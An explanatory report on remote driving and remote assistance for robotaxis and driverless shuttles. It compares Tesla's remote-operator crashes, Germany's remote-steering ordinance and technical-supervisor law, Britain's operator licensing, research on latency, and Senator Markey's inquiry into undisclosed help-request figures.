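Automated vehicle companies report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla was long the only company with an automated driving system (ADS) that kept every crash description confidential, while Waymo, Zoox, May Mobility and Avride filed detailed accounts. Tesla's descriptions became public in spring 2026 and included crashes that happened while a person was driving remotely.

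In July 2025, a Tesla robotaxi in Austin stopped and would not move forward. The safety monitor on board asked for help, and a remote operator took over and increased the speed. The operator then drove "up the curb and made contact with a metal fence", according to a report quoted in Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The car was moving at 8 mph, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Robotaxi Teleoperators Are Crashing Cars Into Fences and Barricades*. In January 2026, another remote operator in Austin drove a robotaxi into a construction barricade. Both cars had a safety monitor on board and no passengers.

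EVwire, an electric-vehicle news site, counted three crashes involving a remote operator in Tesla's disclosures, two of them below 10 mph. In July 2026, Electrek also reported a remote-operator crash in Houston, which may be the third. Markey had asked each company to describe any crash in which remote staff played a part. Steakley did not answer that question in the letter, though both Austin crashes had happened by then.

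EVwire reported 17 Tesla incidents in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026, and other drivers were at fault in many of them. Two of the 17 is a noticeable share for remote driving, which Tesla calls a rare last resort. It does not give a crash rate, because Tesla has not published how often its staff take control or how far they drive. The two cars had also stopped in places where the ADS could not or would not continue, and a driver inside might have found those places difficult too.

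The safeguards in Tesla's letter would not obviously have prevented the July crash. The car had stopped before the takeover, and its speed stayed below the 10 mph cap. A speed limit reduces the damage from hitting a kerb, but the remote driver still has to judge where the kerb is.

### Germany's remote steering ordinance

Germany has detailed rules for remote drivers in the federal transport ministry's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), usually shortened to StVFernLV. The ordinance came into force on 1 December 2025 and expires at the end of November 2030. The separate rules for driverless vehicles under technical supervision remain unchanged.

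Under the ordinance, the remote person is legally the driver for as long as they steer the vehicle or are required to steer it, even if they let go of the wheel. They may not drive two vehicles at once or carry dangerous goods, and must observe the normal limits on driving and rest hours. The vehicle's keeper must employ the driver, and both driver and equipment must be in Germany.

Before a shift, the driver takes a breath test for alcohol. The control desk then continuously checks that the driver is present and attentive. If the driver leaves, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. An inattentive driver first gets a warning, and the vehicle stops if the warning has no effect.

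In Germany, the Federal Motor Transport Authority must approve the vehicle together with its remote steering equipment, and a state authority must approve the area where it may operate. This limits the argument about gaps between areas, since a company can use a remote driver to cross a gap only if the state has approved that stretch as well.

Germany's technical annex deals mainly with what happens when the remote driver sees something late, misses it or loses the connection. The ministry capped remote driving at 80 km/h. The vehicle must have emergency braking, plus lane-keeping assistance if it uses motorways. Both the passengers and the remote driver must have an emergency stop. The driver's desk must show a forward view at least 210 degrees wide and play sounds from around the vehicle, which the driver cannot switch off. If the connection fails, the vehicle must reach a minimal risk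 condition by itself without endangering others.

The ministry also set a limit of 0.2 seconds on total delay, unless the driver slows down. This delay is the time between the camera capturing an image and the desk displaying it, plus the time a command takes to reach the vehicle's steering or brakes. In 0.2 seconds, a vehicle travels 2.8 metres at 50 km/h and 4.4 metres at 80 km/h.

When the delay is longer, the desk must calculate a lower speed at which the vehicle covers no more ground during the delay than it would have covered in 0.2 seconds:

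adjusted speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ measured delay in seconds

With a delay of 0.25 seconds, 50 km/h becomes 40 km/h. If the delay persists once the vehicle has slowed, the calculation repeats from the new speed, so 40 km/h becomes 32 km/h. A connection that stays slightly too slow therefore gradually slows the vehicle to a crawl.

The ordinance suits companies that use remote driving as their main service. heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads* named Vay and Elmo as examples. Vay, based in Berlin, delivers a rental car to the customer, who then drives it normally, and a remote driver collects it afterwards. It has offered the service in part of Hamburg under a special permit since the end of 2022, and in Las Vegas since early 2024. Vay has also driven cars in Berlin from a desk in Barcelona, which is not allowed under the ordinance because it requires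 the driver to be in Germany.

Bird & Bird's *Germany*, a law firm's commentary, identified several problems with treating the person at the desk as an ordinary driver. German law requires drivers to put out a warning triangle after a breakdown, secure their load and wait at the scene of an accident, which someone in an office cannot do in person. The employment rule also prevents a private car owner from hiring an outside company to drive the car home remotely. The firm noted that the conference of German transport ministers had objected to the legal basis in October 2024, and that the technology's delays and transmission errors cast doubt on whether the legal condition of preventing road safety risks is met.

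The transport ministry initially saw remote driving as a "bridge technology" on the way to autonomous driving, while industry groups want it to be a permanent form of transport. The trial may help settle this. Each vehicle keeper must commission independent research on how remote driving affects road safety and remote drivers, and whether the rules are appropriate. Interim reports are due every year, and a final report is due 36 months after the vehicle's registration.

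### What delay does to a remote driver

A remote driver steers by delayed video. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* describes the effects of this delay. The driver misjudges the vehicle's position and heading, most of all in curves, where the direction keeps changing. Even a driver who judges the position correctly responds late. Compensating for both problems takes mental effort, which leaves less attention for other road users. The paper reports that these problems persist at delays of 150 to 250 milliseconds, which are typical of fast 5G networks.

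*Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that a steady delay is easier to cope with than an erratic one. A driver can learn to turn the wheel slightly early if the car always responds a fifth of a second later, but cannot learn a pattern that keeps changing. *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of the research, describes long and variable delay as an unsolved problem that makes remote operation nearly impossible.

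Delay can cause errors even at walking pace. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), a remote operator changed lanes in a test vehicle at 0.65 and 1.2 metres per second. At the higher speed, about 2.7 mph, with a delay of 500 milliseconds on a banked road, the inner wheel was an average of 15 centimetres over the lane border, though this was measured over only three runs. Software that assisted the operator made the deviations much smaller, which supports pairing a remote driver with automation in the vehicle.

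The network is only one source of delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) compared steering commands with the vehicle's response over about 250 seconds of driving and found lags of up to 750 milliseconds. The steering response depended mostly on the vehicle's control system and steering mechanism. The researchers considered their system safe only below 20 km/h. Germany's 0.2-second limit would not capture all of this lag, because it covers only the time until the command reaches the steering, before the wheels have turned.

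The low speed limits that researchers recommend are close to Tesla's cap of 10 mph (about 16 km/h). Germany's cap is five times as high, which the ordinance justifies with a much faster connection and emergency braking. The two approaches suit different jobs, since a rental car limited to 16 km/h would be too slow for most streets.

*Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), a study of remote driving on public streets in Las Vegas, found that safety-related events were most frequent among drivers with less than 200 kilometres of remote experience. These events included braking late for traffic signs and reacting impatiently to other road users. A driver who takes control only as a rare last resort may need a long time to accumulate 200 kilometres on the road. Simulators and private test tracks could provide some of the missing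 experience. Steakley wrote that Tesla's staff train behind the wheel and practise on simulated cases.

### The companies' delays in metres

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his inquiry, compared the delays that companies disclosed. The distances below show how far a vehicle travels during each one-way delay, excluding human reaction time.

| Company and link | One-way delay | At 10 mph | At 30 mph | At 60 mph |
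|---|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, typical | 100–140 ms | 0.4–0.6 m | 1.3–1.9 m | 2.7–3.8 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 2.2 m | 6.7 m | 13.4 m |
| Waymo, American centres (median) | 150 ms | 0.7 m | 2.0 m | 4.0 m |
| Waymo, centres abroad (median) | 250 ms | 1.1 m | 3.4 m | 6.7 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 0.9 m | 2.7 m | 5.4 m |
| Motional, vehicle to staff | 300 ms | 1.3 m | 4.0 m | 8.0 m |
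| Motional, staff to vehicle | 80 ms | 0.4 m | 1.1 m | 2.1 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 1.5 m | 4.5 m | 8.9 m |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed | – | – | – |

A remote driver would experience the delay in both directions. Motional's two figures add up to 380 milliseconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels about 5 metres. If Waymo's link is equally fast both ways, the total for its American centres would be about 300 milliseconds. Both totals exceed Germany's 200-millisecond limit, and the German measure may also include camera and screen delays that the companies left out. Under the German rules, neither company could drive its cars from these centres at normal speeds, though neither says it wants to.

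Markey's office cited a 2019 study by Neumeier and colleagues, which found that remote driving can become dangerous at a delay of only 300 milliseconds. Tesla's missing latency figure is therefore the most important gap in the table, because Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose staff drive cars directly. At Tesla's 10 mph cap, a car would travel 1.3 metres during a total delay of 300 milliseconds, which could be enough for it to drive onto a kerb instead of stopping next to it.

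When remote staff give advice, their thinking time matters much more than the connection delay. If an assistant takes five seconds to study a scene and answer, using one of Waymo's centres abroad would add about 0.2 seconds, assuming the extra delay applies in both directions. McNamara said Waymo does not use remote driving because that kind of control is sensitive to delay.

Senator Markey's office objected that an assistant's guidance could arrive too late in a dangerous situation. It also argued that a vehicle that pulls over when it loses contact depends on timely human information. Both objections challenge the companies' claim that their vehicles can always stop safely unaided. The office acknowledged that no research or federal standard has established how much delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

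## The case for a supervisor named in law: Germany's technical supervision

German law allows driverless vehicles on public roads only if a qualified person holds the role of technical supervisor. This person does not normally drive the vehicle or watch it continuously. The law sets the supervisor's duties, whereas American companies decide for themselves what their remote assistants must do. The authorities must withdraw a company's permission to operate if it no longer has a suitable supervisor.

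The role of technical supervisor comes from sections 1d to 1l of the Road Traffic Act (StVG), which took effect on 28 July 2021, according to the law firm Luther's *Sondernewsletter Autonomes Fahren*. The federal government (Bundesregierung) proposed these sections in its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). It argued that EU approval rules had always presupposed a driver, and that Germany would lose its lead in the technology if it waited for international rules. It intended the German rules to fill the gap until EU law caught up. The practical details are in the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV, 2022), an ordinance from the transport ministry (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr).

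### Why the supervisor must be a human being

Section 1d(3) of the Act defines the technical supervisor as the natural person (a human being, not a company) who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and release manoeuvres for it. The definition depends on what the person can do and does not mention watching the road.

The ministry tied the role to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that Germany has joined. The convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. An amendment that took effect in 2016 accepted automated systems that a driver can override or switch off. A driverless taxi has no driver to do this, so Germany gave a person outside the vehicle the power to switch it off at any time. This preserved some of the human control that the treaty assumed.

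The supervisor was always a slightly awkward fit for the convention's driver requirement, because the supervisor is not a driver under German law. The treaty argument weakened further in July 2022, when a new Article 34 *bis* took effect. It treats the requirement as met when a vehicle uses an ADS that complies with the country's own technical and operating rules. Germany could now probably change who holds the role without breaching the convention, so the case for a human supervisor has to rest mainly on safety and accountability.

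The ordinance also assumes that the supervisor is a person. The supervisor needs a driving licence and a clean enough driving record, which a company cannot have, and may have to drive a vehicle that has broken down.

### One blocked lane, step by step

Suppose a driverless shuttle in a German city comes up behind a broken-down bus. It can pass only by crossing a solid white line, which traffic law forbids. The oncoming lane is empty, and a human driver might go round anyway.

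1. **The shuttle stops.** It must put itself into a minimal risk condition if it could continue only by breaking traffic law. Under section 1d(4), this means stopping in the safest place possible and switching on the hazard lights.
2. **It proposes a way forward.** The shuttle sends the supervisor one or more possible manoeuvres, such as crossing the line for 20 metres, with data that allow the supervisor to judge the situation.
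3. **The supervisor contacts the passengers.** The government's bill required this immediately whenever a vehicle entered a minimal risk condition, along with any steps needed to keep traffic safe.
4. **The supervisor investigates.** Under section 14(3) of the ordinance, they must establish what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary before they may end it. They must also record the result.
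5. **The supervisor decides.** If the data are good enough to judge the manoeuvre and it would not endanger traffic, the supervisor releases it. Otherwise the shuttle stays where it is.
6. **The shuttle carries out the manoeuvre.** It steers, brakes and watches for traffic itself. The supervisor has given permission but has not taken over the driving.

Under this procedure, a person decides whether the vehicle may depart from an ordinary traffic rule, and the ADS only works out how it could do so. The closest American equivalent is Motional's practice, in which a stopped vehicle sends its plan to a remote assistant for approval. German law requires the approval, and the supervisor must also be able to explain afterwards why the vehicle stopped.

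If the stopped shuttle endangers traffic, it must leave the road immediately. The supervisor then investigates using the stored driving data. If a defect caused the stop, the supervisor must drive the shuttle manually until the fault has been properly repaired. A defective vehicle may travel to a safe stopping place only at walking pace with its hazard lights on, except while slowing down.

Anyone who takes over manually must be in the vehicle or close to it. At walking pace, a person may use a remote control, but only within six metres of the vehicle, and the manufacturer must enforce this distance technically. Manual driving at higher speeds requires a driver's seat on board. A German fleet therefore needs staff nearby who can travel to a defective vehicle, as well as supervisors at desks. The separate rules for remote driving, the StVFernLV, do not change this.

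The ordinance is stricter still for vehicles without conventional controls such as a steering wheel. They can leave a minimal risk condition only when the supervisor prompts them to, even if the obstacle has gone, whereas a Waymo car can resolve its own help request and carry on.

### Refusing a manoeuvre and switching the vehicle off

The supervisor can also suggest a manoeuvre instead of choosing one the vehicle proposes. The government's bill allowed this when some other problem left the technical equipment unable to manage the driving task alone. The vehicle had to request a manoeuvre with enough time to spare and then carry it out by itself.

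The vehicle must check any manoeuvre that the supervisor prescribes. Under section 1e(2) of the Act, it must refuse any that would endanger people and enter a minimal risk condition instead. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a review of German law by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, reproduces the provision. Waymo and the other American companies describe a similar refusal as a design choice, but in Germany it is a condition of approval.

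The refusal rule covers only danger to people. It does not apply to a manoeuvre that would scrape a parked car, although the vehicle's general duty to avoid collisions should still prevent that. The rule also depends on the vehicle detecting the danger, so it does not protect a pedestrian whom the sensors miss.

The supervisor and the people on board can deactivate the ADS at any time. The government's bill gave this power only to the supervisor, and passengers gained it later. After deactivation, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, so the ADS still has to choose a safe place to stop. Deactivation does not cut the power or brake the vehicle abruptly.

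Parliament also changed the purpose of the stop known as a minimal risk condition. The bill defined it by the safety of other road users and third parties. The committee recommended that the Bundestag, the lower house, replace this definition, and the enacted version adds the safety of the vehicle's passengers.

The vehicle must also stop by itself if it reaches the edge of its approved area, develops a fault that affects its driving, or loses its radio link to the supervisor, or if someone gains unauthorised access to that link. The manufacturer must give the emergency services a safe way to shut down the autonomous functions after a crash, so that the vehicle cannot start moving while they work.

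### What the manufacturer, the keeper and the supervisor must do

A driverless service needs two permits before it can start. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) approves the vehicle and its ADS, and the responsible state authority approves the operating area. On federal roads under federal administration, such as motorways, a federal company decides on the area instead. The manufacturer applies for the vehicle permit, and the keeper, which in a driverless taxi fleet would normally be the fleet operator, applies for the area permit.

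| Party | Before service | In daily operation | When something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Writes the safety and IT security concepts, the operating manual and a catalogue of test scenarios; trains supervisors | Obtains approval before changing an approved vehicle | Reports tampering with the vehicle or its radio link (2021 bill) |
| Keeper | Has the area approved; appoints a supervisor; provides rooms and IT systems | Checks vehicles daily and inspects them fully every 90 days; stores operating data (2021 bill) | Documents defects and repairs; gives the authorities reports on request |
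| Supervisor | Proves qualifications; completes the manufacturer's training | Assesses proposed manoeuvres and the vehicle's signals about its condition | Deactivates the ADS when the vehicle signals that this is necessary (2021 bill); investigates stops |

The keeper's daily check starts with a test drive to activate the systems, followed by checks of the brakes, steering, lights, tyres, chassis, sensors and other safety equipment. The people responsible for this work generally need a master craftsman's qualification in vehicle mechanics or an engineering qualification with three years' experience. They also need training from the manufacturer. The vehicle must pass the main roadworthiness inspection every six months.

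The data rules make the supervisor's work traceable. The 2021 bill required the keeper to record how often and when the supervisor released manoeuvres, every outside command the vehicle received, and the delay on the connection. Events that triggered recording included every intervention by the supervisor, every crash and every near-crash. German authorities could therefore obtain figures that American companies have withheld from Senator Markey. The authorities may use the data only to check compliance with the permits, so the rules give the public no right to see it.

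The penalties fall more heavily on the companies than on the supervisors. The ordinance lists five administrative offences, including operating a vehicle without a permit and withholding documents from the regulator. None covers a supervisor who approves a bad manoeuvre or fails to investigate a stop.

### Qualifications and staffing

Section 14 of the ordinance requires a German supervisor to have a degree or a state-certified technician's qualification in mechanical, vehicle, electrical, aerospace or aircraft engineering. The supervisor must also complete the vehicle manufacturer's training and hold a licence for that class of vehicle. They must submit a certificate of good conduct and extracts from the driving registers. Anyone with more than three penalty points is ineligible.

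With the keeper's consent, the supervisor may use helpers who have at least three years' professional experience in transport or the motor trade. Helpers do not need an engineering degree, but they must train with the manufacturer at least once a year and pass a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. A helper with the right driving licence may release manoeuvres and drive the vehicle manually.

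People with practical experience could therefore do much of the daily work at the desks, supervised by an engineer. The ordinance is less clear about who may investigate after a stop. Section 14(3) assigns the investigation to the person appointed as supervisor, but section 14(2) allows helpers for the supervisor's duties in general, which suggests that a helper may investigate too, provided the supervisor remains responsible for the result.

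Section 14 sets no staffing ratio, so a supervisor may in principle be responsible for one vehicle or for 100. The Act requires the vehicle to manage without constant monitoring. By contrast, a remote driver in Germany may drive only one vehicle at a time.

The law limits the number of vehicles per supervisor only indirectly. When applying for an operating area, the keeper must prove that a vehicle can be deactivated, and a manoeuvre released, at any time. If this is no longer guaranteed, the authority must revoke its approval. It can also add conditions to an approval at any time to ensure the requirements are met, which might allow it to set a maximum for a particular fleet. The rule is flexible, but companies have little idea in advance what ratio an authority will accept.

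### Who pays after a crash

If the shuttle's supervisor releases the manoeuvre around the broken-down bus and the vehicle hits a cyclist in the oncoming lane, the cyclist can claim directly from the vehicle's insurer. The keeper is liable for damage caused by operating the vehicle even if nobody made a mistake. The only general exception is force majeure, which normally does not include a software error, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. For automated vehicles, the law doubles the maximum liability for personal injury to €10 million.

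The supervisor's legal position is much better than a driver's. After an ordinary crash, German law presumes that the driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. This presumption does not apply to the supervisor, so the cyclist would have to show that the supervisor negligently broke a legal duty, for example by releasing the manoeuvre without looking at the data. The keeper's compulsory insurance must also cover the supervisor.

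The manufacturer may be liable if the vehicle was defective, perhaps because its software should have detected the cyclist and stopped. EU product liability law now expressly counts software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line. In May 2026 the German government had only a ministerial draft of its implementing law.

In practice the keeper's insurer pays first and may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The research service considers this recovery the main unresolved problem, because insurers find it hard to prove a software fault without access to the vehicle's data. The law protects victims well but is less helpful in determining whether the supervisor's judgement or the ADS caused the crash. The recorded releases should help establish the cause, if the insurer can obtain them.

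### How the role compares with remote assistance and remote driving

J3016 classifies people by what they are doing at a particular moment, while the German Act assigns a standing responsibility. The supervisor's main task, approving a manoeuvre that the ADS then performs, is close to remote assistance. The power to deactivate the vehicle goes further than advice because the vehicle must comply. Deactivation still isn't remote driving under J3016 if the ADS performs the whole stop.

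| Duty or power | Remote assistant (J3016) | Remote driver (J3016) | Technical supervisor (Germany) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | Not required; responds to events | Required while driving | No constant monitoring; responds to the vehicle's signals |
| Choosing a manoeuvre | May suggest one | Decides and carries it out | Releases the vehicle's proposal or, in some cases, prescribes one |
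| Overruling the ADS | No | Yes | Can switch it off, but cannot make it endanger people |
| Steering and braking | No | Yes, from a distance | Only on board, or within six metres at walking pace |
| Following up a stop | Helps the trip continue | May move the vehicle | Must investigate and record the cause |
| Qualifications | None in J3016 | None in J3016 | Engineering or technician's qualification, manufacturer's training and driving licence |

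The broader British definition of remote driving includes watching the road, ready to intervene. It would not cover a German supervisor who only responds to signals, but it probably would cover one whose employer told them to watch the video and switch off the vehicle at the first sign of danger, even though both have the same job title in Germany.

### Britain licenses a company instead

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns the responsibility to an organisation. The government can license an operator, which can be a company, for what the Act calls "no-user-in-charge" journeys, where nobody in the vehicle is responsible for it. The operator is generally responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. A separate organisation, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the vehicle drives.

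The British licence does not depend on one engineer, so the operator can divide the work between shifts, teams and sites. The regulator can act against the company that sets the staffing budget, for example by fining it or suspending its licence. But an organisation can spread a task so widely that nobody at the desk feels responsible for stopping a vehicle. The regulator would have to prevent this through the licence conditions.

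German law also holds a company responsible, so the contrast with Britain is smaller than it first appears. The keeper needs approval for the operating area, must provide what the supervisor needs to do the job, and is liable for damage without fault. The law also requires an individual with prescribed qualifications and the authority to stop the vehicle. It is too early to compare results, because the British licensing scheme depends on further regulations that the government planned to have in place in the second half of 2027.

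### No regular service yet

Germany has little operating experience to show how well its system works. On 27 April 2026 the KBA told parliament's research service that no vehicle in Germany held an operating permit for Level 4. It had approved about 250 vehicles for testing Level 3 or Level 4 functions. None of the Level 4 pilot projects had moved into regular operation.

Unlike in regular service, a company testing autonomous functions must ensure constant monitoring by a reliable technical supervisor who is present on site. The tests can therefore show whether the driving software works, but they provide little evidence of whether a supervisor in an office can judge a manoeuvre from the data.

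Projects reported since April were also still at the test stage. In Hamburg, the Volkswagen subsidiary Moia began carrying selected passengers in July with a safety driver on board, according to ecomento's *Moia startet in Hamburg Testbetrieb mit Fahrgästen* (2026). It plans to use up to ten autonomous vehicles in the project. In Munich, three electric minibuses began test drives with safety staff and no passengers, as ecomento's *München startet Test mit autonomen On-Demand-Elektrofahrzeugen* (2026) reported in September. Motor AI still had a person in the driver's seat of its Berlin vehicles but hoped to get permission to drive without one the following year, according to the Berliner Zeitung's *Selbstfahrende Autos rollen durch Berlin-Mitte*.

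Kizilirmak (2026) pointed out in *Robotaxis in Deutschland* in late September that robotaxis are already allowed in principle. The KBA can also approve Level 4 vehicles under a European route, in small series of up to 1,500 a year. The German rule on operating areas would still apply to vehicles approved this way. Several industry groups want approval for larger series.

The supervisor requirement alone does not explain the slow start. The research service reviewed studies and industry statements and found that the most common complaint was the lack of internationally harmonised rules and standards. The Association of German Transport Companies (VDV), whose members run buses and trains, said in 2025 that regular driverless service was already possible in principle and that only details needed changing, though some of these changes required more experience.

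### What critics object to

One criticism is that the law is unclear about how much attention the supervisor must pay. The Act requires a vehicle to be able to drive without constant monitoring, but commentators often describe the supervisor as someone who monitors the vehicle from outside and intervenes in emergencies. If a vehicle drives into a flooded street without sending a signal, a supervisor who only has to answer signals has probably broken no duty, but a court might ask why a supervisor who also has to monitor the fleet did not notice.

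The supplier Continental called the monitoring duties very extensive and asked for simpler ones. The VDV saw open questions about responsibility and liability in everyday operation, especially where companies work together and one relies on another's qualified staff. The signal-based reading fits the Act better, because a vehicle that needed someone to notice its mistakes would not meet the requirement to drive without constant monitoring. But under this reading, as in Waymo's system, a vehicle that fails to detect a problem may never request help.

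Another criticism is that the role may overload one person. A supervisor may have to assess a manoeuvre, speak to worried passengers, investigate the stop and write a record while other vehicles wait. If each of the 1,593 long stops by Waymo's cars during the San Francisco blackout had counted as a minimal risk condition under German law, and each investigation had taken five minutes, the investigations would have taken about 133 hours. Many of those stops might not have qualified, and the investigation can wait if a vehicle has to be cleared from the road first. But even a quarter of that work, about 33 hours, would overwhelm a single supervisor.

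One named supervisor cannot personally cover a fleet that runs around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one desk at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours each, before counting holidays and illness. Several supervisors must therefore share the fleet, or helpers must do much of the work.

Cost is the third complaint. A 2024 study by the Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Engineering found that companies considered the qualifications required for technical supervision and the daily checks too demanding. The research service cautioned that such studies often draw on industry opinion, so a study may not independently confirm a company's complaint. In 2021 the German government estimated that the new rules would cost commercial keepers about €10.5 million a year in total. This was a forecast for an industry that did not yet exist, and it does not show how much one supervisor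 adds to the price of a trip.

The keeper must also report every new or replacement staff member to the authority without delay, with the same certificates and register extracts as in the original application. This is manageable for a pilot with five people, but the keeper of a fleet with hundreds of staff and normal turnover would be sending in documents all year.

### Bitkom's proposal and the replies

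In February 2026 the German digital industry association Bitkom proposed changing the definition of the technical supervisor so that a legal person, such as a company, could be named (*Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten*, 2026). The company would assign clear operational roles to its staff, which Bitkom argued would make the division of work more practical and fleets easier to scale. Bitkom also wanted a simpler procedure for adding neighbouring streets to an approved area when the safety concept stays the same.

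The existing rules already provide part of what Bitkom wants. The supervisor can delegate to helpers without engineering degrees, who can release manoeuvres. The keeper can be a company and already carries most of the financial risk. Naming a company as supervisor would therefore reduce staffing less than it might seem, since someone would still have to look at each proposed manoeuvre.

Making the company the supervisor would matter more for responsibility. At present one qualified person answers for the supervision and can legally switch off a vehicle even when the company would prefer to keep it running. The change would remove the personal risk from an employee who may have little influence over staffing or software, but it could also make it harder to find out who decided what. A compromise would be to license the company and still require a named, qualified person on every shift with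 the power to stop vehicles. This would keep the main safety benefit of the German rule without making one engineer responsible around the clock.

Parliament has not adopted Bitkom's idea so far. A federal law of 12 May 2026 amended the ordinance, but the ordinance still requires the supervisor to be a natural person. The government's bill for a fifth amendment to the Road Traffic Act, which was before parliament in early 2026, proposed, among other changes, replacing the Act's term "highly or fully automated" driving with "automated driving". Germany has no Level 4 vehicles in regular service, so neither Bitkom nor defenders of the current rule yet have German operating data on how many vehicles one supervisor can handle.

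## The case that remote staff should be licensed, counted and reported

American companies keep private the kind of figures that German keepers must record for the authorities, and critics want this to change. They argue that a person whose answer alters a car's path affects everyone in that path, even if the ADS does the steering and braking, so the public should know who these people are, what qualifies them and how often they act.

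The companies' accounts support much of this. A Motional vehicle waits for a person to approve its plan, and a Waymo assistant can draw a path for the car to consider. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on an assistant's wrong answer. Koopman's warning that a vehicle can be confused without detecting it strengthens the case, because safety then depends partly on whether anyone outside the vehicle notices.

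### What Markey asked and what the companies withheld

Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat on the committee that oversees transport, sent his questions to the seven companies on 3 February 2026. Eleven of the 14 questions covered daily operations, including how often staff gave help, where they were based, and their licences and drug testing. The others covered crashes, training and internal policies. His staff followed up in writing and published their findings on 31 March, along with the companies' letters.

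Most importantly, no company disclosed how often its staff help its vehicles. Markey had asked for the number of sessions per mile or per trip, and for the share of sessions in which a person's input changed the vehicle's driving plan.

| Company | Reply on how often staff help |
|---|---|
| Aurora | The frequency "varies"; the company is confident in its procedures |
| May Mobility | The rate keeps changing, and the figures "aren't comparable and could be misleading" |
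| Motional | Gave the changing mix of requests, but no rate |
| Nuro | Details could expose security weaknesses, private data or proprietary information |
| Tesla | Left the question out and cited trade secrets for what it had not answered |
| Waymo | The figure is a trade secret, and the raw number of requests is "not material" |
| Zoox | Described how requests work, but gave no rate |

Tesla also did not answer the questions on delay, crashes and internal policies. No company supplied a copy of its internal policies or the number of staff at each site, although Waymo gave the total number on duty.

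The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey concluded that the companies were hiding their vehicles' "true level of autonomy". The companies have a commercial reason for secrecy, because they sell their vehicles as driverless and a high rate of human help would weaken that claim. But a company with a low rate might also keep it secret to avoid showing competitors how advanced its technology is, so the refusals alone don't show whether a company's rate is high or low.

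The investigation relied on what companies chose to tell Senator Markey, and his staff reported no site visits or examination of logs. He had also taken a position before the companies answered. When he opened the inquiry, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) warned that hostile actors could seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". The report calls Waymo the only company with overseas staff, but Markey questioned only seven companies. Anyone can still check the refusals against the published letters.

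Several companies refused to make information public but did not refuse all disclosure. Interiano offered Markey's office a briefing that would protect Aurora's proprietary information. Aurora had already briefed the office in October 2025. Tesla offered to discuss other ways to address the senator's concerns. McNamara objected to putting Waymo's figures in a letter that might become public without legal protection.

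### Whether a count of help requests would tell the public anything

Waymo says it keeps its request figures secret because they would give competitors insight into its engineering progress and growth plans. This is plausible, since a falling rate in a new city would show how quickly the ADS was adapting. But it is a much weaker reason to withhold the figures from a regulator that can protect confidential data, and that regulator could use them to check Waymo's claim that its requests per mile have fallen.

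May Mobility's objection, that companies' figures are not comparable, is stronger. Waymo's ADS may request context even when it could confidently proceed, while another company's vehicle might send a request only after it is stuck. Waymo's vehicles could then send ten times as many requests and drive just as well. A regulator could address this by defining what to count, such as stops in which the vehicle could not continue until a person responded. A company's own figures would also be comparable from year to year if it kept the same definition.

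The third reply, that the number of requests does not measure safety, has some support from Koopman, who thought frequent calls might be only a cost problem. Publicly ranking companies by their number of requests could even do harm, because a company could improve its rank by making its vehicles request help less often. The suppressed requests might include those where a person's answer was most needed.

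McNamara's objection applies better to the raw count in Markey's question than to the share of sessions in which human input changes the driving plan, because the count includes requests that the ADS resolves before anyone answers, whereas the share excludes them. The share also shows how often a remote assistant's mistake could affect the driving.

Suppose remote assistants changed the car's plan on one in 100 of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides, and one in 1,000 of their answers was wrong. That would be four wrong answers a week. If they changed the plan on half of all rides, the same error rate would produce 200. These rates are invented, but they show why an accuracy figure means little without a count of the answers given. The ADS would catch some of the errors, so a regulator would also need to know how often it rejected advice.

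The frequency of requests for remote help also matters for staffing, as the San Francisco blackout showed. A regulator that knew the normal and peak rates could judge whether a company had enough people for the next blackout. A city deciding whether to allow several hundred more cars needs that level of detail, though the public may not.

### Overseas staff and driving licences

Waymo's overseas staff first drew wide attention at a Senate hearing on 4 February. Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, acknowledged that some of its remote staff worked in the Philippines but could not say how many, according to Blaze Media's *In Senate hot seat, Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate its* (2026). Markey objected that Waymo's cars had replaced taxi drivers and the company was now sending the remaining human jobs abroad. Less than two weeks later, McNamara told him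 that about half of Waymo's remote assistants worked in two Philippine cities and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

Markey objects to overseas staff on grounds of delay, data protection and security as well as jobs. The extra delay matters little when staff only advise the vehicle. Data protection is a better argument, because foreign law may govern a centre that receives live video of American streets. Waymo requires staff to work on company devices. It supervises the overseas staff both directly and through vendors, whereas Aurora and Tesla use only their own employees.

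Markey's phrase "driver-like control" overstates what an intruder could do at a company whose remote staff only give advice, although an intruder could still send false advice. That could happen at an American centre too, so the case for keeping the work in the United States depends on whether a foreign centre is easier to break into or harder for American authorities to protect. Neither Markey nor Waymo published evidence on that.

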